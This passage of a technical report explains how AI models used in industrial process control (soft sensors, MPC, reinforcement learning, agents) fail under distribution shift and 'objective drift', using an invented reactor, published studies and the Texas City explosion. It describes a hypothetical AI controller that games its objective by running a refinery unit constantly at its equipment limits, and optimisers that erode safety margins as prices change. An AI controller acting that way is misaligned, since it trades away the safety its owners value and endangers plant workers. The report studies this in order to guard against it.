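# Distribution shift and objective drift in AI models used for industrial process control

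## What AI models do in a process plant and how they go wrong

Industrial process control is the automatic regulation of plants that handle materials or energy in bulk, such as refineries, chemical works and district heating networks. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and computers adjust valves, pumps and heaters to keep those quantities where engineers want them. Most of this automation follows fixed rules. Plants have also used statistical models for many years, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. Machine-learning models, which learn from data instead of following programmed rules, now estimate quantities that no instrument can measure and predict how a plant will respond. In some plants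 they also choose the settings.

An AI model that controls a process plant can fail because the plant changes and its data stop resembling the data the model learned from. The model can also do harm while working as designed, if it gains efficiency by running the plant closer to a dangerous limit. In that case nobody gets an error message, and the production figures improve.

### The layers of control

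The worked examples use one invented plant, a packed-bed reactor, which is a vessel full of catalyst pellets with a reacting gas flowing through it. The reaction gives off heat, so the temperature climbs along the bed, peaks at a hot spot and falls again as the reactants run out. A coolant around the bed carries the heat away. Running the reactor hotter makes more product, but too much heat ruins the catalyst and can start a runaway, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction releases still more heat.

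Instruments and valves form the bottom layer. The reactor has thermocouples (electrical thermometers) at fixed depths in the bed, but the hot spot moves between them, so no instrument measures the peak temperature.

Simple feedback loops come next. Each compares one measurement with its set-point, or target value, and moves one valve to reduce the difference, called the error. The usual rule adds three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and the speed at which the error is changing. One such loop holds the reactor's coolant temperature, but it receives no information about the hot spot or the price of the product.

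Model predictive control (MPC) coordinates many loops at once. Every minute or so, the MPC program starts from the latest readings and uses a model of the plant to predict how the hot spot would respond, over the next hour or so, to possible sequences of changes in feed and coolant. It picks the cheapest sequence that keeps every prediction within its constraints, sends only the first move to the loops, then waits for new readings and plans again. Replanning corrects for a good deal of error in the model because each plan starts from the plant's latest measured state. The correction is only as good as the readings, though, and the hot spot's reading is itself an estimate from another model.

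Economic optimisation runs more slowly, often over hours. A program uses prices, feed quality and a model of the whole unit to calculate the most profitable operating point, then passes it to the MPC as a set of targets. Because running the reactor hotter is more profitable, that point is as close to the temperature limit as the engineers allow.

The safety instrumented system is separate from all of this, with its own sensors, logic and valves. Its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement reaches a trip value, in this case by shutting off the feed. Its logic is fixed, and a sound design prevents the MPC and the optimiser from changing it.

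The reactor's safe operating limit is 180 °C at the hot spot. A safe operating limit is the value of a process variable beyond which the plant needs some predetermined action to prevent harm, such as a cut in the feed rate. The trip value is 185 °C. The optimiser's target is 177 °C, which leaves a back-off of 3 °C. Back-off is the distance engineers deliberately keep between a controller's target and a limit to allow for error and disturbance. Ordinary variation around the target has a standard deviation of 1 °C. If that variation follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the hot spot spends about 0.13% of the time above 180 °C, or roughly twelve hours in a year of continuous running.

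Back-off, a number that somebody typed in, is easy to confuse with the safety margin, which is the distance between where the plant really operates and its safe operating limit. Nobody can read the safety margin off a screen when the temperature shown is an estimate. If the estimate runs 2 °C low and the controller holds it at 177 °C, the real hot spot averages 179 °C. The back-off is still 3 °C, but the safety margin is now 1 °C, and the hot spot is above the limit about 16% of the time instead of 0.13%. The trip value is still six standard deviations away, so the safety system would almost never act, and operators couldn't tell from the lack of trips whether the plant was staying within its limit.

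### Where the learned models sit

The estimate comes from a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity the plant cannot measure directly or often enough. The reactor's soft sensor uses the thermocouple readings, feed flow and coolant temperature to calculate a figure for the hot spot. It sits just above the instruments and does not control any valves itself, but the MPC treats its output as a measurement, so an error in it moves valves within minutes. Engineers judge a soft sensor by its residuals, the differences between measured values and the model's predictions (measured minus predicted). The plant most needs residuals for the hot spot, but they are scarce there because each one requires somebody to take a reference measurement.

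A learned prediction model replaces equations in the MPC or the optimiser that engineers derived from physics or from plant tests. It does not control anything directly, but its predictions determine which moves are treated as safe. If it underpredicts the heating that follows an increase in feed, the MPC will go ahead with the increase.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can replace the planning step. An RL program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself until the rewards are high. This produces a policy, a function that turns readings directly into moves. A policy can take the place of the MPC or the optimiser, and it can change whatever set-points or valves the engineers connect to it. It is harder to inspect than an MPC program, which contains its temperature constraint as a line that an engineer can find and check. In a policy,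 the constraint may be present only as the effect that a penalty during training had on the policy's behaviour.

A language-model adviser uses alarms, logs and written procedures to produce explanations and suggestions for the operator. These can influence what the operator does, but the adviser cannot change anything in the plant directly unless someone gives it permission to write to the control system. With that permission it becomes an AI agent, which CISA defines as software that can process data, make decisions and start actions on its own.

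CISA also sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, a common scheme that numbers a plant's computer systems from level 0 (field devices) to level 5 (business networks). Feedback controllers are at level 1, operators' screens and supervisory control at level 2, and site-wide systems at level 3. CISA says predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models typically stay at levels 4 and 5, perhaps using data exported from the plant. Suppliers are already bringing language models to lower levels. Experion Cognition, a control-room product from the American automation supplier Honeywell, includes a small language model and runs on level 3 hardware, with level 2 as an option, according to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026). The language model's main task is to convert written operating procedures into automated instructions, which the plant's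 own experts check before operators can use them.

### Distribution shift

All of these models depend on a resemblance between past and present data. Write x for a model's inputs and y for the quantity it estimates. For the reactor's soft sensor, x is the set of thermocouple, flow and coolant readings and y is the true hot-spot temperature. The data then have a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

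P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x)

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. It can come from a change in P(x), which describes which inputs occur and how often, in P(y given x), which describes the likely output for a particular set of inputs, or in both.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y given x) stays the same. Suppose a plant raises its feed rate above anything in the training data. The chemistry has not changed, so a perfect model of it would still be right. But the soft sensor is a curve fitted to the data its designers had, and training did not constrain the curve beyond that data.

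In concept drift, P(y given x) changes. As the catalyst near the inlet ages, more of the reaction takes place deeper in the bed, and the hot spot moves away from the thermocouple that was closest to it. The same readings now correspond to a hotter peak, so a soft sensor that was accurate last year underestimates the peak temperature, even if every input is still within the range of its training data.

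The right repair depends on which of the two has happened. After a covariate shift, the old data are still correct and the engineers need more data from the new region. Concept drift makes some of the old data misleading, and adding to them will not help much. CISA's guidance puts both under one heading, "AI Model Drift", which is reasonable for a general audience but too broad for someone who has to fix a soft sensor.

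Real cases often don't fit the definitions neatly. A thermocouple that slowly starts to read low alters both the inputs and the relation between the recorded inputs and the true peak, so the fault counts as concept drift even though nothing in the reactor has changed. A model can also cause its own covariate shift. If operators ran the bed cautiously while the plant was collecting training data, and an optimiser then uses the soft sensor to run the bed hotter, the soft sensor will operate in conditions that its training data barely covered.

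### Objective drift

In this report, objective drift means a growing gap between what a controller optimises and what the plant's owners want, shown by a loss of safety margin. The term has other meanings in AI research. Drift in this sense can occur even if the software has not changed and has no aims of its own.

Objective drift takes three forms. The objective may never have given the safety margin any value, so the optimiser uses it up wherever that is profitable. The objective may have balanced profit against a penalty for running hot, using prices that have since changed, so that the penalty no longer outweighs the gain. Or an update, such as a revised reward or a supplier's new software version, may have changed the objective.

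The reactor example shows why the two kinds of drift need separate names. Suppose the product price rises and the optimiser, with nothing to stop it, raises its target from 177 °C to 179 °C. The soft sensor is accurate and the screen shows 179 °C. The plant now spends about 16% of its time above the safe operating limit, as it did when the soft sensor read 2 °C low. Retraining the soft sensor would fix the earlier fault but not this one.

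### What plants had deployed by late 2026

Most public accounts of AI in process plants, including the performance figures, come from the companies that sell or run the systems. The suppliers on a June 2026 conference panel, described in Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026), said the Middle East was furthest along in adopting industrial AI. They said North American companies were more cautious, partly because earlier digital experiments had disappointed them. The panel expected AI to speed up decisions and optimisation, but not to replace process control systems.

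The word "autonomous" is common in this material and refers to quite different arrangements. The important difference for safety is whether the AI advises a person or acts on the plant.

Chambroad (Jingbo), a private refiner in Shandong, uses an AI model to carry out plant operations as well as to make predictions. The model, TPT, is a transformer that the Chinese automation supplier SUPCON trained on time-series data and installed with a set of agents built around it. *人民日报报道* (2026), a promotional article on the Chinese financial news site 新浪财经, lists separate agents for switching between crude oils, switching between bitumen grades, predicting quality, optimising in real time and handling alarms. A change of crude used to take eight hours and more than a hundred manual operations. The system now automates it, and Zhao Peihui, a control engineer at the bitumen plant, says the staff have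 gone from operating to supervising. As a soft sensor, TPT also predicts the salt and water in the crude and the softening point of the bitumen every few minutes.

The 新浪财经 article gives SUPCON's figures, reporting that manual operations fell by more than 80% and that the swing in furnace outlet temperature narrowed from ±2 °C to within ±1 °C. Its opening summary also presents 90% fewer alarms and gains of over 5 million yuan a year per unit as results achieved, but the detailed case further down calls both of them estimates. A drop in alarms could come from either a calmer plant or a stricter alarm filter. With less temperature variation, a plant can either keep a larger margin from the limit or move its target closer to the limit at the same risk, and the article gives no figure that would show which of these happened.

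It is less clear how much the AI does on its own in Honeywell's trial at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. When Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Cognition in June, it promised "recommendations and automated decisions" and called the Ruwais work a live proof of concept, with commercial sale to follow in the third quarter. Writing for Honeywell in August, Ford (2026) said in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* that an AI agent at Ruwais had identified and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight". Ford treats this as closed-loop operation, in which the software acts without waiting for a person. But in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026), Honeywell's Graeme Laycock describes a system that makes changes the user has approved, and that the user can pause.

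These descriptions are compatible if the permissions are adjustable. Most plausibly, the agent did act at Ruwais, as a trial, and a buyer can require approval before the product acts. The scope of its actions also seems narrower than "autonomous operations" suggests. Control Global's example of closed-loop action is replacing a drifting sensor's value with a calculated one. Colin Hams, who manages the product, stressed that the system does not invent responses while the plant is running, because process experts have verified each situation beforehand. This is handling upsets rather than choosing the most profitable temperature, but it still carries a risk of distribution shift, because replacing a thermocouple's reading with a calculated value puts a soft sensor into the control loop in place of an instrument when something is already wrong. None of these accounts lists the set-points or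 valves that the agent at Ruwais could move.

The reported gains at Ruwais are projections. Borouge's January 2026 announcement, carried by Zawya, said the results "indicate the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%. Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais* later described them as "indicating a rise" of up to 20%, with downtime down 20% and operating costs down as much as 15%. Borouge was still planning to assess whether to extend the technology across the site. Honeywell's work elsewhere looks more advisory. Ford reports that Honeywell's software at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery predicted possible alarms up to ten minutes ahead and left the response to the operators, while Chevron uses Honeywell's guidance on handling alarms.

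Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemicals group Evonik, uses software called COMPAS that only advises operators. At Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, it helps them separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of very similar molecules. Evonik says its team built a physics-based simulation of the process, checked it against real operating data, ran more than a million scenarios through it, and trained fast models to reproduce the results. A dashboard shows the recommended operating point, and the operator decides. The company reports about 6% less steam per unit of product and over 8.8% less CO₂ in the first applications.

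Training on simulations is a sensible way to address covariate shift. Evonik points out that historical data cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, and a simulator can supply the rest. Training on simulations offers less protection against concept drift, because if the equipment fouls or wears, both the simulation and the models trained on it go out of date.

Evonik also writes that plants of this kind have traditionally run with "safety margins", which COMPAS helps to trim. These margins protect product quality. Operators use extra steam to separate the mixture more thoroughly than the specification requires, so that they are sure of meeting it. Misjudging that margin spoils some product. Trimming the margin at the reactor's hot spot would reduce the 3 °C that keep the catalyst below its safe operating limit.

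## Testing how the model responds to changes in the plant

Good results on last year's data are evidence of how a model performs under last year's plant conditions. To judge how it will behave next year, engineers need to list the likely changes to the plant, estimate how much each will alter the model's output, and test the model's response to them before it controls anything.

### An inventory of changes

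The table covers the example reactor, which is invented, so the time scales are rough assumptions. A real assessment would take them from maintenance records and laboratory results.

| Change | Type of shift | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Thermocouple drift | Concept drift: the same recorded readings go with a different peak | Weeks to years |
| New feedstock | Covariate shift if an instrument measures the difference, concept drift if none does | Hours, at a change of tank |
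| Catalyst ageing | Concept drift | Months to years |
| Fouling on the coolant side | Concept drift, plus covariate shift as the controller runs the coolant colder | Weeks to months |
| Maintenance | Either type, as a sudden step | Hours |
| New operating range | Covariate shift | Immediate, but planned |
| The controller's own new behaviour | Covariate shift | Minutes to weeks after switch-on |

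A change in feedstock can cause either type of shift, depending on whether the plant measures the change. If an analyser measures a richer feed, the soft sensor receives an unusual input, but the relation it learned can still hold. If the feed contains an impurity that no instrument detects, the same readings correspond to a different peak, and the data don't include the cause.

*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mismatches between a soft sensor and its plant into five kinds: a fixed offset in a reading, a proportional error, a hidden change in load, a change in how fast the process responds, and a change in the relation between the model's internal state and its target. A change in response speed is easy to overlook. For example, a thermocouple in a fouled protective tube may still reach the right temperature, but late,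 so it passes every test on steady readings and fails when the temperature rises quickly.

Gradual and sudden changes need separate tests. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, found both in semiconductor production, with gradual drift as equipment aged and abrupt shifts after maintenance or process adjustments. In their data the target quantity itself moved towards higher values over several months. (Their introduction uses "covariate drift" for a change in the relation between sensors and target, which is concept drift in the terms used here. The vocabulary is not settled, so it is worth checking definitions before comparing results.)

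Testing should concentrate on changes that arrive faster than engineers can repair the model. Zong and colleagues say that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining take hours or days, during which a biased estimate can affect control, alarms and production schedules. Catalyst ages slowly enough for engineers to retrain the soft sensor along the way, but a change of tank is too fast for that, so the model already in service has to handle it.

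### What the old controller's logs leave out

The controller's own behaviour is the hardest thing to test, because no record of it exists until the controller runs. Plants usually have years of logs, but these cover only what the previous controller and its operators did.

Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, set out the consequences for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a historical log without trying anything on the plant. Each log entry holds a state s (the readings), an action a (say, a change in coolant temperature), a reward r and the next state s′. The program fits a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Training pulls Q(s, a) towards a target:

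target = r + γ · (the largest value of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

The factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The log supplies r and s′. But the maximum is over all possible actions in s′, and the old controller took only one of them, so Q's values for the others are guesses.

Taking the maximum then turns random errors into a consistent overestimate. Suppose ten untried coolant moves are all equally good, and the errors in their Q estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The largest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 units too high on average. That inflated value enters the target for the preceding state, and then spreads backwards through the log. The finished policy favours the actions whose value the program has most overestimated. Because the program learns offline, it can't try those actions and use the poor rewards to lower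 its estimates.

HOFLON is a partial remedy. It learns a Q function from the log, along with a model of the region that past states and actions occupied. While the plant runs, it picks the action with the highest Q value after subtracting penalties for leaving that region and for moving the controls too fast. Durkin and colleagues tested it on a polymerisation reactor's start-up and on a paper machine changing grades. In both cases it beat Implicit Q-Learning, a leading method that avoids the problem by never evaluating actions outside the log. On average, it also beat the best run in the historical data.

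Durkin and colleagues describe the learned region as a model of which actions are safe. That is true only to the extent that the operators in the log kept the plant safe. If they sometimes ran the bed above 180 °C without incident, the region includes those hours too. The penalty is also soft, so a high enough predicted reward can outweigh it. HOFLON reduces extrapolation errors, but it doesn't replace a temperature limit.

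Operators' habits can also make logs misleading as training data for a prediction model. Suppose operators always lowered the coolant temperature when a rich feed made the bed run hot. In the log, cold coolant would then coincide with a high peak temperature in the bed. A model fitted to those data may estimate the peak quite well while the same operators are in charge, but an optimiser that uses the model to choose moves could warm the coolant when the bed needs cooling. To measure the coolant's effect on the bed, engineers need data from periods when someone changed the coolant temperature for reasons unrelated to the bed's temperature, such as during a planned step test.

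### When the model is steep

A small change in an input can produce a large change in a model's output. An input's local gain is the change in output divided by a small change in that input, with the other inputs held constant. The local gains at one operating point make up the model's Jacobian, or gradient if the model has a single output. Engineers can find them by changing each input slightly in turn and running the model again. The output of a model built from decision trees moves in jumps, so a very small change in an input will usually have no effect. For these models, the change should be about as large as the instrument's error.

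Suppose the reactor's soft sensor has three thermocouple inputs, with local gains of 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5. If all three temperatures rise by 1 °C, the estimate rises by 1 °C, which is sensible. Now suppose each thermocouple can be wrong by up to 0.5 °C. The worst combination has the first and third reading low and the second reading high:

0.5 × (2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 2.0 °C too low

If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 °C, the standard deviation of the estimate's error is only about 0.7 °C. If all three instruments read 0.5 °C low together, the estimate is 0.5 °C low. Instrument errors can therefore use up anywhere from almost none to two-thirds of the 3 °C back-off, even when every instrument is within its specification.

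The Jacobian describes one operating point, and the gains may be larger somewhere else. A Lipschitz bound covers a whole region. It is a number L such that, for any two sets of inputs x and x′ in the region,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × (the largest difference in any one input)

In the example, L can't be below 4, the sum of the absolute gains. If that sum reaches 10 in some corner of the region, errors of 0.5 °C can move the estimate by up to 5 °C there. For a common type of neural network, multiplying the largest gains of the layers gives a valid L, but it is often too large to be useful.

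A bad model can still have a low L. A soft sensor that always reported 177 °C, for example, would have an L of zero but would miss any runaway.

### Worst-case and typical disturbances

Wong, Schneider and colleagues measured how much steepness can matter in a model of a fuel injector. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020), they trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 32 units, to estimate how much fuel an injector had delivered. Its inputs were a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another. Based on the noise they had observed, they allowed errors of up to 1% in each reading of the series and 0.1% in the single reading. They then searched within those limits for the combination of errors that most distorted the network's estimate.

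| Training method | Mean relative error, clean data | Random noise | Worst noise found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% |
| With random noise added | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% |
| Robust | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% |

Random noise raised the standard network's error by about a third, while worst-case noise of the same size raised it to more than six times its clean value. Very small injections account for much of these averages, because dividing an error by a small true quantity gives a large relative error. For injections in the largest fifth of the range, worst-case noise still raised the error nearly sixfold, from 2.53% to 14.74%.

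Robust training replaces each training input with the whole set of inputs that noise could produce. An algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on the network's output over that set, and training reduces the error at whichever bound is further from the true value. Wong and colleagues also used the bounds to prove that no noise within the limits could push the robust network's mean error on their 1,000 test cases above 16.51%. The proof covers only noise around those cases, so it does not limit the error if the engine or the reactor moves to new operating conditions.

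Robust training lowered accuracy on clean data by about four percentage points, but much of that loss was avoidable. When Wong and colleagues applied the robust training only to the upper range of injections, which they considered more important, the overall error on clean data was 6.53%. The guaranteed limit on error in that range was 10.69%, compared with 17.78% for standard training. At the reactor, the equivalent would be to make the soft sensor robust for peaks near 180 °C and accept less robustness when the bed is cool.

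More recent tests on a simulated chemical plant gave similar results. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, applied ten kinds of sensor fault to nine datasets, one sensor at a time and at twenty levels of severity. One dataset came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation in which a model infers one chemical concentration from 33 process variables. On this dataset, six of the nine models lost no more than 1% of their accuracy, averaged over all the faults. But every model had at least one combination of sensor, fault and severity at which it did no better than always guessing the average of the training data.

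Most of the 33 variables probably matter little to the estimate, so faults in them dilute the average. The severity scale also needs care, because the lowest setting, at which two models failed, includes a sensor stuck close to its usual value. Its readings differ little from normal ones but carry no information.

Across all nine data sets, the model that was most accurate on clean data was also the least robust, with an average error under faults more than twice its clean error. A plant that chooses its soft sensor by accuracy on clean data may therefore pick the least robust model. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) argues for scoring models by their worst fault scenario, since an average can hide failures concentrated in a few places.

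Whether to use the average or the worst case depends on the consequences of an error. For steam consumption, or the quality of a product that blends in a large tank, errors in both directions largely cancel, so the average is the right figure, though it is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of each fault. Where one bad hour can ruin the catalyst, the worst case within instrument error is safer.

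Thermocouple errors can line up without an adversary arranging them, although Wong and colleagues accept that a fuel-injection sensor may never meet the worst combination. A technician who calibrates every thermocouple against the same faulty reference shifts all their readings together. An optimiser can also act like an adversary because, although it can't control the noise, it chooses the operating point. When it searches for the cheapest point with an acceptable estimated temperature, it tends to settle where the estimate is too low. A random sample of past operation understates that risk.

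### When the process is steep

Even with a perfect soft sensor, a small change in a condition such as wall temperature can produce a very large change in the reactor's peak temperature. The chemical engineers Olegh Bilous and Neal Amundson described this effect, called parametric sensitivity, in 1956. They studied tubular reactors without packing, but the mechanism also applies to a packed bed.

At the hot spot, the temperature has stopped rising along the bed and has not yet begun to fall. The heat released there must equal the heat that the coolant removes. Removal is proportional to the difference between the peak temperature T and the coolant temperature Tc, while release grows roughly exponentially with T. A very small change in coolant temperature therefore moves the peak by a factor of

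dT/dTc = 1 / (1 − (T − Tc)/D), with D = RT²/E

where E is the reaction's activation energy (a measure of how strongly its rate depends on temperature), R is the gas constant and T is in kelvin. With E at 100 kJ/mol and a peak of 177 °C, D is about 17 °C. If the coolant is at 167 °C, 10 °C below the peak, the factor is about 2.5. At 15 °C below the peak it is about 9.

For larger changes, the factor underestimates the rise in peak temperature. Solving the balance again with the coolant a full degree warmer raises the peak by 2.8 °C in the 10 °C case. In the 15 °C case there is no solution, because heat release exceeds heat removal at every temperature and the bed runs away. This simple balance holds the reactant's concentration at the peak constant, but in a real bed, hotter gas uses up more reactant on the way to the peak, which reduces the effect. An assessor would therefore want a full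 simulation of the bed before relying on these numbers.

By the same balance, if a catalyst change during maintenance makes the reaction at the peak 10% faster and nobody adjusts the coolant, the hot spot's temperature rises from 177 °C to about 180.7 °C, above the safe operating limit. A controller with a correct estimate would compensate, but a soft sensor trained on data from the old catalyst may not provide one.

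Steady-state calculations can also miss an instability. *Oscillatory thermal instability and the Bhopal disaster* (2010) models the reaction behind the 1984 toxic gas release in India, in which methyl isocyanate reacted with water in a storage tank. A standard heat-balance diagram gives a steady temperature of about 305 K, below the liquid's boiling point of 312 K, even when the surroundings drift slowly up to 292 K. But a stability analysis shows that at about 292 K the steady state becomes unstable, large temperature swings begin, and the modelled reaction runs away. The model is of a stirred tank rather than a packed bed, but tests on a packed bed should also change the slow variable gradually and track the response over time, as well as check the temperature at which the calculation settles. Steep responses also occur outside reactors. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing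 Processes* (Lee, Stone and colleagues, 2025) reports that minor changes in settings can disproportionately alter the pool of molten metal in laser-based 3D printing.

A steep process also limits how smooth a soft sensor can be. If the true peak temperature moves 2.8 °C for a 1 °C change in the coolant, a model that robust training has made too smooth will underestimate the rise.

### How the loop passes an error on

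Feedback normally keeps a process that responds sharply to small changes under control by correcting each disturbance before it grows. But feedback can correct only what it measures, and if a measurement is wrong, the correction introduces an error into the plant.

Write y for the true hot-spot temperature and b for the soft sensor's error, so the controller receives y + b. A controller with integral action, meaning one that responds to the accumulated error, keeps moving the coolant until its measurement equals the target. It comes to rest only when

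y + b = target, and so y = target − b

If the soft sensor reads 1 °C low, b is −1, so the true bed temperature settles at 178 °C while the screen shows the target of 177 °C. If the same soft sensor only fed a display, the bed would still be at 177 °C and the screen would show 176 °C.

A rise in the true peak does show up in the coolant temperature. In the simple balance above, a 1 °C higher peak requires coolant only about 0.4 °C warmer, a difference an operator could easily attribute to a change in feed. The difference is even smaller in processes where the peak responds more steeply to coolant temperature.

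An error that grows with temperature is worse than a fixed one. Suppose the soft sensor learned from data up to 177 °C, and above that its estimate rises only half as much as the true peak temperature. The estimate is exact at 177 °C, so a test there would not reveal the error. The optimiser then raises the target to 179 °C. The controller warms the coolant until the estimate has risen by 2 °C, but by then the true peak has risen by 4 °C, to 181 °C. The reactor is now above its safe operating limit, even though the estimate matches the target.

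### Texas City: a plausible reading from an instrument outside its range

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. It did not involve AI, but it is relevant because a single instrument gave a believable false reading for hours. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower whose level transmitter covered about five feet near the bottom.

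| Time | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 ft) | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 ft) | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 ft) | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 ft) | 158 ft |

The transmitter worked by weighing a partly submerged body, which gets lighter as liquid rises around it. Once liquid covers the body completely, the reading depends only on the liquid's density, which falls as the liquid gets hotter. The Board's tests showed that the flooded transmitter would read 100% in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. At the tower's operating temperature, the liquid had about 0.55 times the density of water, so the flooded transmitter would read 78%. The displayed level therefore fell as the furnace heated the rising liquid.

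The instrument's density setting was wrong for this liquid. Its calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was used for a different process. The relation between reading and level had changed decades earlier, and then the level left the range the instrument could measure.

The false trend was convincing because the operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, which seemed to confirm the trend, and the sight glass was too dirty to read. Comparing the flows into and out of the tower would have exposed the problem, since about 20,000 barrels a day were entering and even the faulty outflow meter showed only 4,100 leaving. But the two figures were on different screens, and the control system did not calculate the balance.

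A reading of 78% is an ordinary input for the soft sensor, so a check that each reading lies within its normal range would have passed it. Adding a few per cent to past readings would not have reproduced the fault. The tester has to start from the true state of the plant, such as a flooded tower or a hot spot that has moved past the last thermocouple, and work out what each instrument would report.

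### A test procedure

These tests are ordered from least to most expensive, and a model that fails one can be rejected before the next begins. Engineers should write down the acceptable result beforehand. For the reactor, the most important result is how far the estimate can fall below the true peak. The mean absolute error is less useful because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

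The first test is a replay, which trains the model on the earlier part of the plant's history and runs it through the rest in order. A random split would hide drift because it puts neighbouring hours into both the training and the test data. Choi and colleagues tested in time order, releasing each true value as soon as the model had made its prediction. The reactor's reference measurements are much less frequent, so a replay there should hold them back for as long as the plant has to wait for them. The test period should include a catalyst change, a maintenance shutdown and a change of feed, with a separate score for each. The test should also include a simple baseline, such as carrying the last reference measurement forward. If the soft sensor is no more accurate than this baseline after a shutdown, operators shouldn't use it during that period.

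The tester next disturbs each input within its instrument's error, using an offset, a slow drift, a proportional error, noise, a delay and a stuck value, and records the change in the estimate. The tester then disturbs several inputs together. Brandt and colleagues changed one sensor at a time and list this as a limitation, because real faults can share a cause. Searching for the worst combination is quick for a small model, and an exact answer may be possible for a very small one. Wong and colleagues needed 15 to 20 minutes to verify all 1,000 of their test cases.

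Testers should then take the model beyond its training range. They should raise the feed rate in steps past the highest value in the data, age the catalyst in a simulator, and plot the estimate against the simulated truth to see whether the estimate follows, flattens or swings wildly. Models built from decision trees need particular attention. They were among the most robust in Brandt and colleagues' tests, and part of the reason may be that an ordinary tree model gives a constant output beyond the last value it learned. That limits the damage from a false reading, but it also means that if the hottest peak in the training data was 178 °C, the estimate may stay near 178 °C while the bed goes to 185 °C.

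The last step is to run the soft sensor, the MPC and the optimiser together in closed loop on a simulated plant. The simulated plant must differ from the model inside the controller, or the test will only check that model against itself. The simulated instruments need realistic ranges and failure modes, so that they can produce a misleading reading like the one at Texas City. In the test, the soft sensor reads 1 °C low, the coolant side fouls over simulated months, the product price rises, and the optimiser responds. Testers should judge each run by the simulated true temperature, not the displayed one. Durkin and colleagues name realistic simulation as a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process plants. A simulator can't test a form of ageing that its designers left out, so several versions with different assumptions are better than one elaborate version. If the simulated safety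 system trips at 185 °C, the run should count as a failure of the controller, even though the trip would have protected the plant.

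## Checking whether the objective protects the safety margin

A controller can pass every simulated test and still use up the safety margin later, because each test covers only the objective and prices used in it. The objective is the formula that an optimiser, an MPC program or an RL training run maximises. Reading it takes less time than running a closed-loop simulation. An engineer needs to find out whether the formula includes a penalty that grows as the plant approaches a dangerous limit, how fast the penalty grows, and who can change it.

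### Why the most profitable point is usually on a limit

Suppose the reactor earns p(T) euros an hour with its hot spot at temperature T. The optimiser solves

maximise p(T), subject to T ≤ 177 °C

where 177 °C is the safe operating limit minus the back-off. If profit is still rising at 177 °C, the answer is exactly 177 °C. It would be lower only if profit peaked earlier, for example because a hotter bed wore out the catalyst fast enough to cancel the value of the extra product. The first case is the usual one. *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* starts from the observation that economically optimal operation typically means running as close as possible to the active constraints, the limits that stop the optimiser from going further.

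If each degree is worth 400 euros an hour, running at 176 °C instead of 177 °C costs about 3.5 million euros a year. Both temperatures satisfy the constraint, and the formula gives no credit for satisfying it by more, so the optimiser treats any margin beyond the stated constraint only as a loss.

Ian Sutton's *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* gives a hypothetical example of an AI controller that is "obedient but unsafe". A refinery trains the controller to maximise throughput in its crude unit, which does the first distillation of crude oil. The designers correctly forbid it to exceed equipment limits, such as the maximum furnace temperature and the point at which liquid floods the column. The controller learns that running very close to those limits raises production by 1–2%, so it runs the unit there continuously. It breaks no rule, but a drifting instrument, a sticky valve or a sudden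 loss of reflux (the condensed liquid that flows back down the column) can now push the unit out of control.

He offers no plant data for the 1–2%, though he says many existing control programs already tend to do this with less freedom. The designers mistakenly used the equipment limits themselves as the controller's constraints. With a back-off, the controller would have settled on the lower figure.

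A back-off on one variable doesn't protect margins that are missing from the objective. Suppose the reactor's optimiser may raise the feed rate as long as the hot spot stays at 177 °C. More feed releases more heat, so the coolant valve opens from 70% to 95% to hold the temperature. The screen still shows 177 °C and the back-off is still 3 °C, but the plant has lost most of its spare cooling. An upset that the valve could have absorbed at 70% now carries the bed past 180 °C. This is objective drift by omission, because the objective left out spare capacity that the owners valued.

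### A penalty that prices have outgrown

Engineers often soften the constraints in an MPC program because a hard constraint can leave it with no solution, for instance when a disturbance has already pushed the bed past the limit. With a soft constraint, the program may plan to exceed the limit but must subtract a penalty from the objective.

Whether the penalty holds depends on the constraint's shadow price. This is the amount by which the best achievable profit would rise if the limit were one unit looser, and mathematicians call it the Lagrange multiplier. For the reactor it is the slope of p(T) at the limit, 400 euros an hour per degree. With a linear penalty of w euros an hour per degree, the objective becomes

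p(T) − w · max(0, T − 177)

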